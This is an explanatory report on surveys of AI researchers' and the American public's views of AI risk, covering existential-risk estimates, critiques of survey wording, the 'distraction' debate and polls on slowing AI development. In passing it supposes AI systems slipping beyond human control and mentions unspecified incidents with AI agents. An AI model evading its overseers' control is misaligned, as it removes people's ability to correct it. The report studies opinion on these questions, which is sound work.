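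The team tried sorting the written answers with software, found it unhelpful, and did the job by hand. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories. After discussion the team settled on 51 and put each answer into as many as three of them. These are the leading worries, with existential risk added for comparison:

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use (deliberate harm) | 10.6% |
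| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Existential risk (16th) | 3.4% |

Nearly 25% of the answers mentioned bad use of some kind, counting overuse and uncritical use as well as the top two categories. Karanam, the team member who coded most of the answers, writes in the essay *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few of these researchers described who would misuse AI or what for. Someone who wrote that AI could be "misused in the wrong hands" may have been thinking of spam or of a biological weapon. The top two categories could therefore include some fears of catastrophe, though at least one person in them wrote that their worry was not rogue superintelligence.

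The 3% also leaves out two related categories. Alignment and control made up 4.0% of answers, and disempowerment, the loss of human agency as AI takes over more decisions, made up 1.0%. If no answer fell into more than one category, the three total 8.4%, more than the share for jobs. Not all of these people had extinction in mind, since a bank's badly aligned lending software could also count as a control problem. Most worries would also have a larger share if combined with related categories. Misinformation, for example, could include manipulation and low-quality AI content.

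With 51 categories, almost any worry will look small. Only 4.5% named bias, a standard example among people who want more attention on present harms, and 3.4% named existential risk. It would be odd to conclude that AI researchers don't care about either. Karanam concedes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", yet the essay's subtitle, on whether researchers are concerned about the existential threat, reads "Our survey suggests not". A question about people's single greatest worry can't support that conclusion, because a researcher who fears extinction almost as much as fraud is counted the same as one who thinks extinction is nonsense.

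Answers differed somewhat between groups. Women named bias more often than men did (8% against 4%). Researchers in companies named hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%) more often than those elsewhere, and almost never named environmental damage. The team compared many categories across several groups, so small gaps like the one on jobs could be due to chance. Researchers in universities and companies were about equally likely to name existential risk.

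Beliefs about artificial general intelligence (AGI) made a larger difference. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most mental work, but the survey did not define the term. Among respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%).

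The half of the field that thinks AGI is inevitable was more likely than the other half to name existential risk, and also more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. The researchers who named existential risk may not be the ones who want fast development, since about 95% of those who think AGI is inevitable named some other worry.

### How 3% fits with 38% to 51%

The older figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. They wrote to about 20,000 people with recent papers in six leading AI conferences and journals and offered payment; 2,778 people (15%) took part. Journalists often quote the survey's finding that the median researcher gave a 5% chance of something like human extinction.

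The survey also had questions about more ordinary harms. A random subset of 1,345 people rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. These are the five that most people thought deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern:

- AI makes it easy to spread false information (86%).
- AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale (79%).
- AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses (73%).
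- Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations (73%).
- AI worsens economic inequality (71%).

Grace and colleagues say they can't tell whether respondents found these scenarios especially likely or especially disastrous. More than 30% of respondents rated each of the eleven scenarios a "substantial" or "extreme" concern, as one would expect when they could give those ratings to as many scenarios as they liked.

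For the extinction figures, all respondents had to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They gave the worst outcome an average probability of 9%, and 38% of them gave it at least 10%.

Each person also got one of three more direct questions, assigned at random:

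| Cause of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Share giving about 10% or more |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 47% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 41% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 51% |

The shortest period these estimates cover is a century, so none of them measures near-term risk. A researcher could give extinction a 10% chance by 2123 and still name criminals' use of AI as their biggest worry, because they think it is almost certain to happen this year.

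The 2023 survey contains evidence that researchers think this way. Of its eleven scenarios, false information ranked first by extreme concern, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh. The conference authors ranked worries in much the same order as the London respondents.

In another part of the survey, researchers read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a very capable AI system may carry out a request exactly as worded and still produce a result nobody wanted. A majority (54%) called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they didn't generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

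The figures are therefore consistent, but still a little strange. If the two groups of researchers hold the same views, then of the 38% or more who give extinction-like outcomes at least a 10% chance, fewer than one in ten would name existential risk as their main worry. The wider count of 8.4% only raises this to about one in five, even though a 10% chance of extinction outweighs almost anything else on the London list in expected harm.

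Distance in time probably explains some of this, since people tend to worry about what they can see happening. Some may also worry most about harms they feel able to prevent. Many researchers may not really believe the percentages they gave, and may have come up with a number because they were asked for one. In the 2023 survey, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

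### Whether forecasting questions manufacture alarm

Critics have challenged the 2023 survey since its results came out. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, explained why he declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many were written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction, and that some required respondents to assume machines will one day outperform humans at everything. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully.

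Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take part but regretted it. He objected that the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

Other critics point to the survey's funders, which include Open Philanthropy. It supports effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly focused on existential risk from AI. O'Donovan and colleagues note that AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, also focuses on existential risk. They add that asking for probabilities hides how diverse and uncertain researchers' views are.

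Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers most of this in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people worried about extinction had little extra reason to take part. About 95% of those who answered any questions finished the survey, so sceptics weren't quitting at the extinction questions. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among respondents who had given those impacts little or no thought, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome was still 5%.

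This is a convincing defence against the charge that worried people dominated the sample. Grace's survey also had about twice the London survey's response rate, whether one counts people who started or people who finished, and the difference is clearer for those who finished.

The last piece of evidence can also support the critics. The group with little or no prior thought about the subject, which includes people who couldn't remember ever thinking about it, gave the same median as everyone else. If 5% were a considered judgment, one might expect people who had considered the subject to differ more from those who hadn't. The result fits a sample free of activists equally as well as it fits a question that almost anyone who takes it seriously would answer with about 5%.

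Other results in the survey show how much wording can matter. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do all human *tasks* better and more cheaply by 2047, but when asked about all human *occupations*, they gave the same chance by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, but the forecasts are 69 years apart. More researchers gave a chance of about 10% or more to AI ending humanity through loss of control (51%) than to AI ending humanity in any way (47%), even though the first can't be more likely than the second, which includes it. That gap is small enough to be random variation.

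In a more dramatic example from a different survey, college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk from AI nearly a million times lower when they first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that nobody seems to have repeated this result, and that someone who really believed in a one-in-a-million chance would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. The second point seems right for conference authors, who regularly work with probabilities, but it doesn't settle whether their real view is 1%, 5% or 10%.

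Grace says that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team didn't need to please anyone. That responds to the suspicion that the team tilted its results, which few critics voiced, but not to the complaint that rich donors with one particular worry decide which surveys exist.

Grace also gives a reason to survey AI researchers even if the numbers are rough. The survey shows that some of them worry about extinction, and that finding hardly depends on whether the median is 2% or 8%. People used to say that nobody who works in AI had this worry, which, if true, would be a good reason for everyone else to relax.

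O’Donovan and colleagues in London call the 3% a "corrective" to the focus on speculative risks, and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", whose effects depend mainly on how people use it. But about half of their respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and most people don't think of a normal technology as inevitable.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

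The argument about surveys is so heated partly because many critics think headlines about extinction do harm. Van Erven called vague talk of extinction a "smokescreen" that hides more urgent problems. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay that disagrees with the editorial, quotes its claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

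A British House of Lords committee also considered fears that AI threatens human existence exaggerated. It didn't rule out a catastrophe, but warned that these fears must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which reports the committee's view, argues that rich countries debate a future disaster while people in countries such as Kenya already live with the effects of online misinformation.

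Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one version of this charge. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, recruited from an opt-in panel. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read five about immediate harms such as bias, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in a single style so that they would differ only in topic.

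All participants then rated various outcomes. In the final and largest experiment, they judged how capable AI is of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome is within ten years, and how large its impact would be. If extinction stories distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should rate those harms lower than the control group did.

People who read the extinction stories rated AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, they also rated immediate harms 0.18 points higher. People thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

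One result did suggest that the extinction stories distracted readers from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read those stories rated the *impact* of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, this difference fell just short of statistical significance. In the third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily have arisen by chance. Taken alone, the third experiment makes a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely, though a smaller one is still possible.

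Some readers have taken this as settling the question. A commentary, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, says it is "simply" untrue that discussing long-term risks distracts from present problems. Hoes is more careful, and told the University of Zurich that such discussion does "not automatically" take attention away from present problems.

The caution makes sense, because most critics are concerned about competition for news coverage, political attention and funding. Someone who reads headlines about extinction can still worry about deepfakes, but a newspaper has only one front page, a parliament has limited time for debate, and a charity that funds research on rogue AI can't spend the same money on studying biased hiring software. The experiments didn't include these limits. They also measured people's views after a single short reading, whereas the critics are complaining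 about years of coverage.

The critics' charge therefore fails as a claim about how ordinary readers react. Testing it as a claim about budgets and legislative time would require different evidence, such as a record of what governments and funders spent before and after extinction became a popular subject. The London survey doesn't support the critics either, because by mid-2024 researchers had been hearing about extinction for well over a year and still mostly named misuse, misinformation and jobs.

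### Who counts as an expert

"Experts" can mean people who build AI, people who study its dangers or people who make policy about it, and these groups give different answers. Grace and colleagues collected results from several earlier surveys, which appear here with their own and one later one:

| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
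| Nuclear and biological risk specialists, 2022 | Same | 2% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Same | 3% |
| General existential risk specialists, 2022 | Same | 4.75% |
| Authors at two AI conferences, 2019 | "Extremely bad" long-run effect of AI that outperforms humans | 2% |
| Authors at six AI venues, 2023 | Same | 5% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk | Adapted from the 2023 survey | About 50% |

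The 15 existential risk specialists gave a median twelve times that of the superforecasters, but with so few of them, their difference from the AI specialists could easily be chance. The last row, from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), covers non-experts who chose to attend an event about the end of humanity. Their answers show how much self-selection can affect results, which is why it matters that Grace's invitation was vague.

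Specialists in AI safety are self-selected too, over the course of their careers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many skilled AI researchers know little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who know least are also the least concerned about catastrophe. Perhaps learning the arguments makes people worry, or perhaps people who already worry are more likely to learn them than people who find the idea silly. A one-time survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Worried researchers can use the result to dismiss their critics as ignorant, while the critics can use it to dismiss them as a clique.

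O'Donovan and colleagues prefer to listen to people who work directly on the technology. They draw on research in sociology suggesting that those closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than those one step removed. That is a reason to distrust confident outsiders, including optimists. But it doesn't mean a computer-vision researcher knows more about fraud than a police officer does, or more about engineered viruses than a biologist does.

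Survey results also depend on which researchers are invited and which ones respond. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the 2023 survey had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, where people work on the harms that critics want discussed. Women were also about a third less likely than average to answer that survey. In the London survey, 81% of respondents were men. Equal numbers of men and women would have put bias at about 6%, moving it from eighth place to fifth if other answers stayed the same.

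Saeri and colleagues' Delphi panel ranked weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, and false information among the five most severe risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a survey of national security professionals, including former senior officials and retired generals and admirals. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership.

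This is a judgment about acceptable risk, which differs from both probability and priority. Someone who thinks a catastrophe has a 1% chance but would tolerate only 0.5% belongs to that majority, while someone who thinks it has a 10% chance but would tolerate 20% doesn't. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, also supported the survey, so the questions about funding that critics put to Grace apply here too.

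No single group is the best judge of every question. Conference authors are good judges of what AI systems can do and how they fail. People who study attacks, epidemics or power grids are better judges of how likely a failure is to cause mass deaths, though their forecasts should be checked wherever possible. Deciding which risks should come first is partly a question of values, and training in machine learning gives researchers no special authority on that.

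### What the surveys are too old to show

The fieldwork for the 2023 survey ended less than a year after ChatGPT launched. The London survey came out in March 2026, but respondents answered it in June and July 2024. When the first results appeared, Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) pointed out that the responses predated reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Grace ran another round in 2024, but its results were still "coming soon" when the *FAQ* appeared in late 2025.

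Since then, prominent researchers have become much more outspoken. In September 2026, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling the idea of racing ahead at all costs "absurd". It also reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, was leaving because he thought both companies were "gambling with our lives".

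By July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI progress could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to find ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. They wanted the option to slow down later, which is compatible with full-speed development today.

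A statement like this proves that serious worry is common enough inside the companies to gather more than a thousand signatures. It can't show what share of employees agree, because people who disagree or fear losing their jobs don't sign. It also doesn't show whether the signatories worry more about losing control of AI than about misinformation or unemployment.

More than half of the AI researchers questioned in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026). In Grace's 2023 survey, only 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% chose faster progress. Opinion may well have shifted, but the difference between these figures doesn't measure the change because the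 surveys asked different questions. The newer survey could also have found a majority without any shift in opinion if worried researchers were more likely to take part.

Researchers could also become more alarmed without changing their answers to the London question very much. In 2024, those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment about 5% of the time. If every researcher had shared that belief and answered the same way, the total would still have been only about 5%. Extinction would overtake misuse in the answers only if researchers felt it was close, as Christiano and others now say it is. Asking the same open question again would be a simple way to find out how many of their colleagues agree.

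## Public concern and the wish to slow AI down

Across American polls from 2025 and 2026, more people feel negative about AI than positive, and most think it is developing too fast. The sizes of these groups are much less clear. In 2023, the share of Americans in favour of slowing AI down ranged from 33% to 82%, depending on how pollsters asked.

Explaining why people want AI slowed down first requires knowing what they want. Someone who agrees that AI is moving "too fast" may not want a pause or a ban, and may rarely think about it.

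### How worried people are

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five probability-sample surveys from 2026. The figures below come from that comparison, except for Gallup's figure for harm, which comes from Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's data, which come from its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*.

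| Pollster and dates | Adults | Subject of the question | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% | 9% |
| Gallup and Bentley University, 4–11 May | 3,270 | Whether AI does more harm or good | Nearly 40% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 | Whether AI will do more harm or good in one's daily life | 55% | 34% |
| Annenberg, 2026 | About 1,300 | AI's effect on the country over ten years | 42% | 17% |
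| Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 17% "extremely bad" | 2% "extremely good" |

Negative answers outnumber positive ones in every row, by nearly six to one in Pew's survey but only about 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's.

One reason is that Pew Research Center (2026) offers a middle answer. It asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both, and in June 37% chose "equally". Quinnipiac's question had no such option. Its positive share was almost four times as large as Pew's, while the negative shares were about the same, so many mildly hopeful people seem to choose the middle when they can. But Pew's question is also about feelings and Quinnipiac's is about effects, so the middle answer may not explain the whole gap.

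In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 30 September 2026, 38% of respondents said they were "very" concerned and 35% said they were "somewhat" concerned "that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival".

Roser takes this to mean that 73% of Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival. They may well believe that, but even someone who thinks the chance is only one in a thousand could sensibly be "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen. When pollsters have asked for a probability, the answers have varied widely. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) cites one survey in which the median American gave extinction by 2100 a 1% chance and another in which the median was 15%.

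Quinnipiac also found that 52% of people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own. The AI researchers in the London survey had similar priorities, naming misuse far more often than extinction.

In Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while those in Europe and North America were more nervous. Ipsos's *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that most Americans call AI's effect on society today mixed, with 35% calling it negative and 10% positive. American polls are therefore a poor guide to world opinion. Ipsos usually runs its international surveys online, though, so in poorer countries they miss many people who live outside cities or have little money.

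### What people think AI will harm

People are much more likely to see AI as a danger to society than to themselves. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, report a University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults from a commercial online panel, conducted from 7 to 16 October 2025. One question was "How risky do you think artificial intelligence will be for" society, the average American and "you personally". A matching question covered benefits. Each had five possible answers, and these are the shares who chose one of the top two:

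| | Society | The average American | Oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 48.6% | 34.7% | 24.1% |
| Beneficial | 25.5% | 22.7% | 25.3% |

Half as many people see high risk from AI for themselves as for society, but nearly the same share see large benefits for both. People are about as likely to expect large benefits as high risk in their own lives.

Wishful thinking could explain this, since people often assume that bad things will happen to someone else. But the gap could also be reasonable. If AI were about to put a fifth of workers out of a job, everyone could rightly call it a serious risk to society, while most could rightly feel safe themselves. Surveillance or a rigged election can also badly damage a country's institutions without changing most people's daily lives much.

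It is harder to explain why people see less risk for themselves than for the average American, because the respondents, taken together, are average Americans. They could still all be right if most of the harm falls on a minority, which would raise the average risk above what a typical person faces.

Registered voters answered similarly in a Fox News poll that Balara (2026) reported in April. When asked about privacy, 63% said AI hurts and 13% said it helps. The split was 56% to 21% for job creation and nearly even, at 30% to 26%, for their own lives.

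Americans are more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than to be very worried about job loss. In a CBS News (2026) poll of 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 May 2026, 65% said AI would decrease the number of jobs in the United States and 18% said it would increase it. In the Bentley-Gallup survey that month, nearly eight in ten expected fewer jobs over the next decade. But in an Economist/YouGov poll described in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, only a quarter of Americans were "very worried" about job loss, and another quarter were not worried at all.

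In the same poll, people in households earning under $50,000 a year were more likely to be concerned about losing work to AI (56%) than those in households earning more (47%). Some people have a specific threat in mind. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota interviewed for Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), described imagining self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate around the clock.

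One result of the Wisconsin survey doesn't fit Roser's title. More people expected the use of AI in science and technology to improve the average person's life (45.4%) than to make it worse (34.9%), and 61.2% supported AI research. The mention of science may have made people think of medicine more than chatbots. But 69.5% also expected harmful unintended consequences. Many respondents seem to think that AI will do some good, that nobody fully controls it, and that research should continue anyway.

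### How opinion has changed since 2021

Pew has asked its question about concern and excitement in each of the last six years. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* gives these results:

| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
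| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the increase in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, the first months after ChatGPT's launch. Concern has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, and because the margin of error is about two points, these later changes may be due to chance.

The 2021 figure may also be slightly too low. That year, as Roser points out, Pew prefaced the question with a short definition of AI that mentioned recognising speech and pictures, which perhaps made AI sound fairly harmless.

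The flat line since 2023 doesn't mean that feelings have stopped changing. A person who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is now terrified would give Pew the same answer both times. Other questions do show opinion souring:

- In the Bentley-Gallup surveys, the share saying AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in 2026. Gallup notes that attitudes had improved for the two years before that.
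- The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% in April 2025 to 64% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).
- The share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, as Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports.

Pew's own latest survey, of 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October 2026, also found more negative views of AI (Park 2026, *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*). More people now worry that AI is moving too fast. Expectations about its effects on schools and the environment have also become much worse, mainly because young adults have become more pessimistic.

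The groups that worry most have changed too. In 2023, AI Impacts found that younger people and Democrats tended to be more optimistic about AI. In the Wisconsin survey two years later, nearly equal shares of Democrats (48.7%) and Republicans (47.0%) saw a high risk to society. By June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans told Pew they were more concerned than excited. In September, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told another pollster that AI was developing too fast.

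Part of that last gap may exist because a Republican who says AI is moving too fast is also disagreeing with President Trump. He has opposed slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage. The two parties are much closer on whether the government should keep AI under human control, a question that doesn't involve taking sides on Trump's policy.

The results by age are less consistent. In the Wisconsin survey, the share seeing a high risk to society fell steadily with age, from 57.4% of people aged 18 to 25 to 44.1% of those 65 and over. But in the Economist/YouGov poll, people 65 and over were the most likely to say that AI is advancing too quickly (79%). AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* reports that in a 2025 Harris poll for Axios, 91% of baby boomers wanted companies to take AI slowly, compared with 63% of millennials.

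Perhaps older people dislike the speed of change without expecting great harm, while many younger people expect harm but also benefit a lot from AI. In the Wisconsin survey, people aged 26 to 35 were the most likely to see large benefits for society, and were also more likely than older respondents to see high risks.

The samples may matter too. YouGov and Harris use opt-in panels, which can be especially unreliable for young adults. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, it got 3%.

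### What opposition to rapid development can mean

Opposition to rapid development is the wish that AI be developed more slowly, paused or stopped. Headlines often treat several different opinions as if they were all this one:

- **Too fast** is a judgment about the current pace. It suggests that a person would prefer a slower one, but not that anyone should enforce it.
- **Slow down** means that development should continue at a lower speed.
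- **Pause** means halting some or all development for a fixed time or until some condition is met.
- **Stop** means halting it with no plan to resume.
- **Regulate** means setting rules, which may or may not slow anything down.

The best recent figure for how many people think AI is developing too fast comes from a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They questioned 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel between 24 and 28 September 2026. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Another 27% said the pace was about right, according to Fortune.

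That poll came amid alarming news about AI agents, when even some heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. But the news can't fully explain the result. TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reports that 71% of Americans had already told YouGov in May that AI was moving too quickly.

About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Someone could hold this view and still want the fastest possible progress, so it isn't the same as opposing rapid development.

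Most people who want action seem to want AI slowed rather than stopped. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September 2026, found that Americans favoured slowing AI development but not stopping it. When Quinnipiac asked that month what American AI companies should do, the most popular of four answers was to slow down (47%), while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated". The second answer describes a pause, because development could resume after the evaluation, so these figures don't show how many people would want AI stopped for good.

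Support for regulation is broader than opposition to rapid development, and it includes many people who like AI. In the Annenberg survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports that 43% of those who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the country agreed. They may want rules because they plan to keep using AI, just as people who fly want rules for aircraft.

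Some regulation questions do mention speed. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if it slows development. In 2025, Gallup asked people to choose between keeping rules for safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. About 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure.

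People who think it is worth slowing AI development to meet certain standards don't necessarily want the slowdown for its own sake. If companies could meet the same standards at full speed, many of these people might no longer object.

### How wording moves the figures

The polls of 2023 and early 2024 are too old to show what people think now, but they are useful for studying how wording affects answers, because pollsters asked similar questions within a few months of one another. The table uses the polls that AI Impacts collected, plus one from *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* and one from Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up*. The last column leaves out everyone who chose a middle answer or had no opinion.

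| Question | Slower | Faster | Share for slower among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate, slow or keep the same pace? (Public First) | 33% | 11% | 75% |
| Is the pace too fast, too slow or fine? (AIMS) | 49% | 2.5% | 95% |
| Slow down, or develop and deploy more quickly? (AI Policy Institute) | 72% | 12% | 86% |
| Go "slowly and deliberately", or speed up? (AI Policy Institute) | 82% | 8% | 91% |
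| Agree with a message for slowing, or one against? (Data for Progress) | 56% | 35% | 62% |
| Scale from 1 (speed up) to 7 (slow down), after an argument for each (Verasight) | 47% | 24% | 66% |

The middle option accounts for much of the difference between 33% and 72%. When Public First let people say that AI should carry on at about the same pace, 39% did so. Many of them would presumably have chosen "slow down" if given only two choices.

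But the last column still ranges from 62% to 95%, so something else is affecting the answers. Support for slowing was lowest when pollsters also made a case for speed. Verasight told people that faster development would bring technology "which makes our lives better and our economies richer", and that slowing down would guard against safety risks and disruption to workers. Only 24% of those who answered chose the far "slow down" end of the scale.

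Support was much higher when the question made slowing sound wise. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for more caution about AI, gave people some brief arguments before asking about going "slowly and deliberately", and few people would want to defend the opposite. AI Impacts warns that several of the other organisations may have had agendas too.

Under every wording in the table, most people who took a side wanted AI slowed, including about three in five under the least favourable wording. But the percentage varies with the wording, so no single figure can be treated as the share of Americans who want AI slowed down.

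Poll results on a pause vary in much the same way. AI Impacts lists three YouGov results from 2023 on a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development, with support at 58%, 56% and 80%. About a fifth of respondents or more had no opinion in the first two, while almost everyone took a side in the third, probably because YouGov offered no way to answer "unsure". When the AI Policy Institute asked about a "legally enforced" pause on advanced AI research, support was only 49%.

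The same problem affects newer polls. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is a survey of 2,000 adults published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Just under two-thirds of respondents supported an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe. A year later, only 30% chose the conditional halt in Quinnipiac's poll, but that poll also offered the option of slowing AI down. Many people who say yes to a pause may simply want slower development and accept whichever form of it the pollster offers.

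Pollsters can also state a drawback of each choice. *Americans to business* (Axios, 2025) reports that in May 2025, 77% of adults wanted companies to take their time over AI and avoid errors, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted AI quickly, even if that led to mistakes. Respondents had no middle answer, and some may have been reluctant to choose an option that accepted mistakes.

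Competition with China is the main political argument for speed, but it doesn't seem to persuade most people. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to a rapid advance to stay ahead of China. In a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, reported by TIME, 50% wanted the United States to use its lead to enforce safety restrictions and testing, while 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. But the cautious option in the second poll was worded as if the United States was already ahead, so respondents didn't have to choose between safety and winning.

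None of these questions includes a very painful downside to slowing AI down. "Delayed breakthroughs" could mean a slightly worse chatbot or a cancer drug that arrives five years late. Support for slowing down might drop a good deal if pollsters specifically mentioned a delayed cancer drug.

### How firmly people hold these views

People can worry about AI without ranking it above other problems. In 2023, according to AI Impacts, fewer than 1% of Americans named AI when Gallup asked for the country's most important problem. When shown a list, people also ranked it below nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. Yet most agreed with a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People can agree with that statement without ranking AI against other problems, whereas naming AI as the most important problem means choosing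 it over problems such as inflation or crime.

The figure may well be higher now, after three more years of rapid progress and a series of incidents with AI agents. Prompted questions can't settle whether it is, because people can call any number of things urgent. In *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, Balara (2026) reports that 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% called it very urgent. In the AP-NORC poll, most adults rated human control, protecting workers, limiting environmental harm and growing the economy all as highly important for AI policy, though some of these aims conflict.

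Few people mention danger when they can say whatever they like about AI. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked people for the first type of AI that comes to mind. Chatbots were the answer for 29%, robots and science fiction for 8%, and jobs for 1%. Only 4% gave a negative opinion of AI, but because the question asked for a type of AI, the 4% is a poor measure of how many people hold such an opinion.

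Many people haven't made up their minds. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours that the general public doesn't think about AI much, and that on some questions around a fifth of people choose "not sure" when Pew offers that answer. If a poll leaves out that option, many of these people will answer as supporters or opponents.

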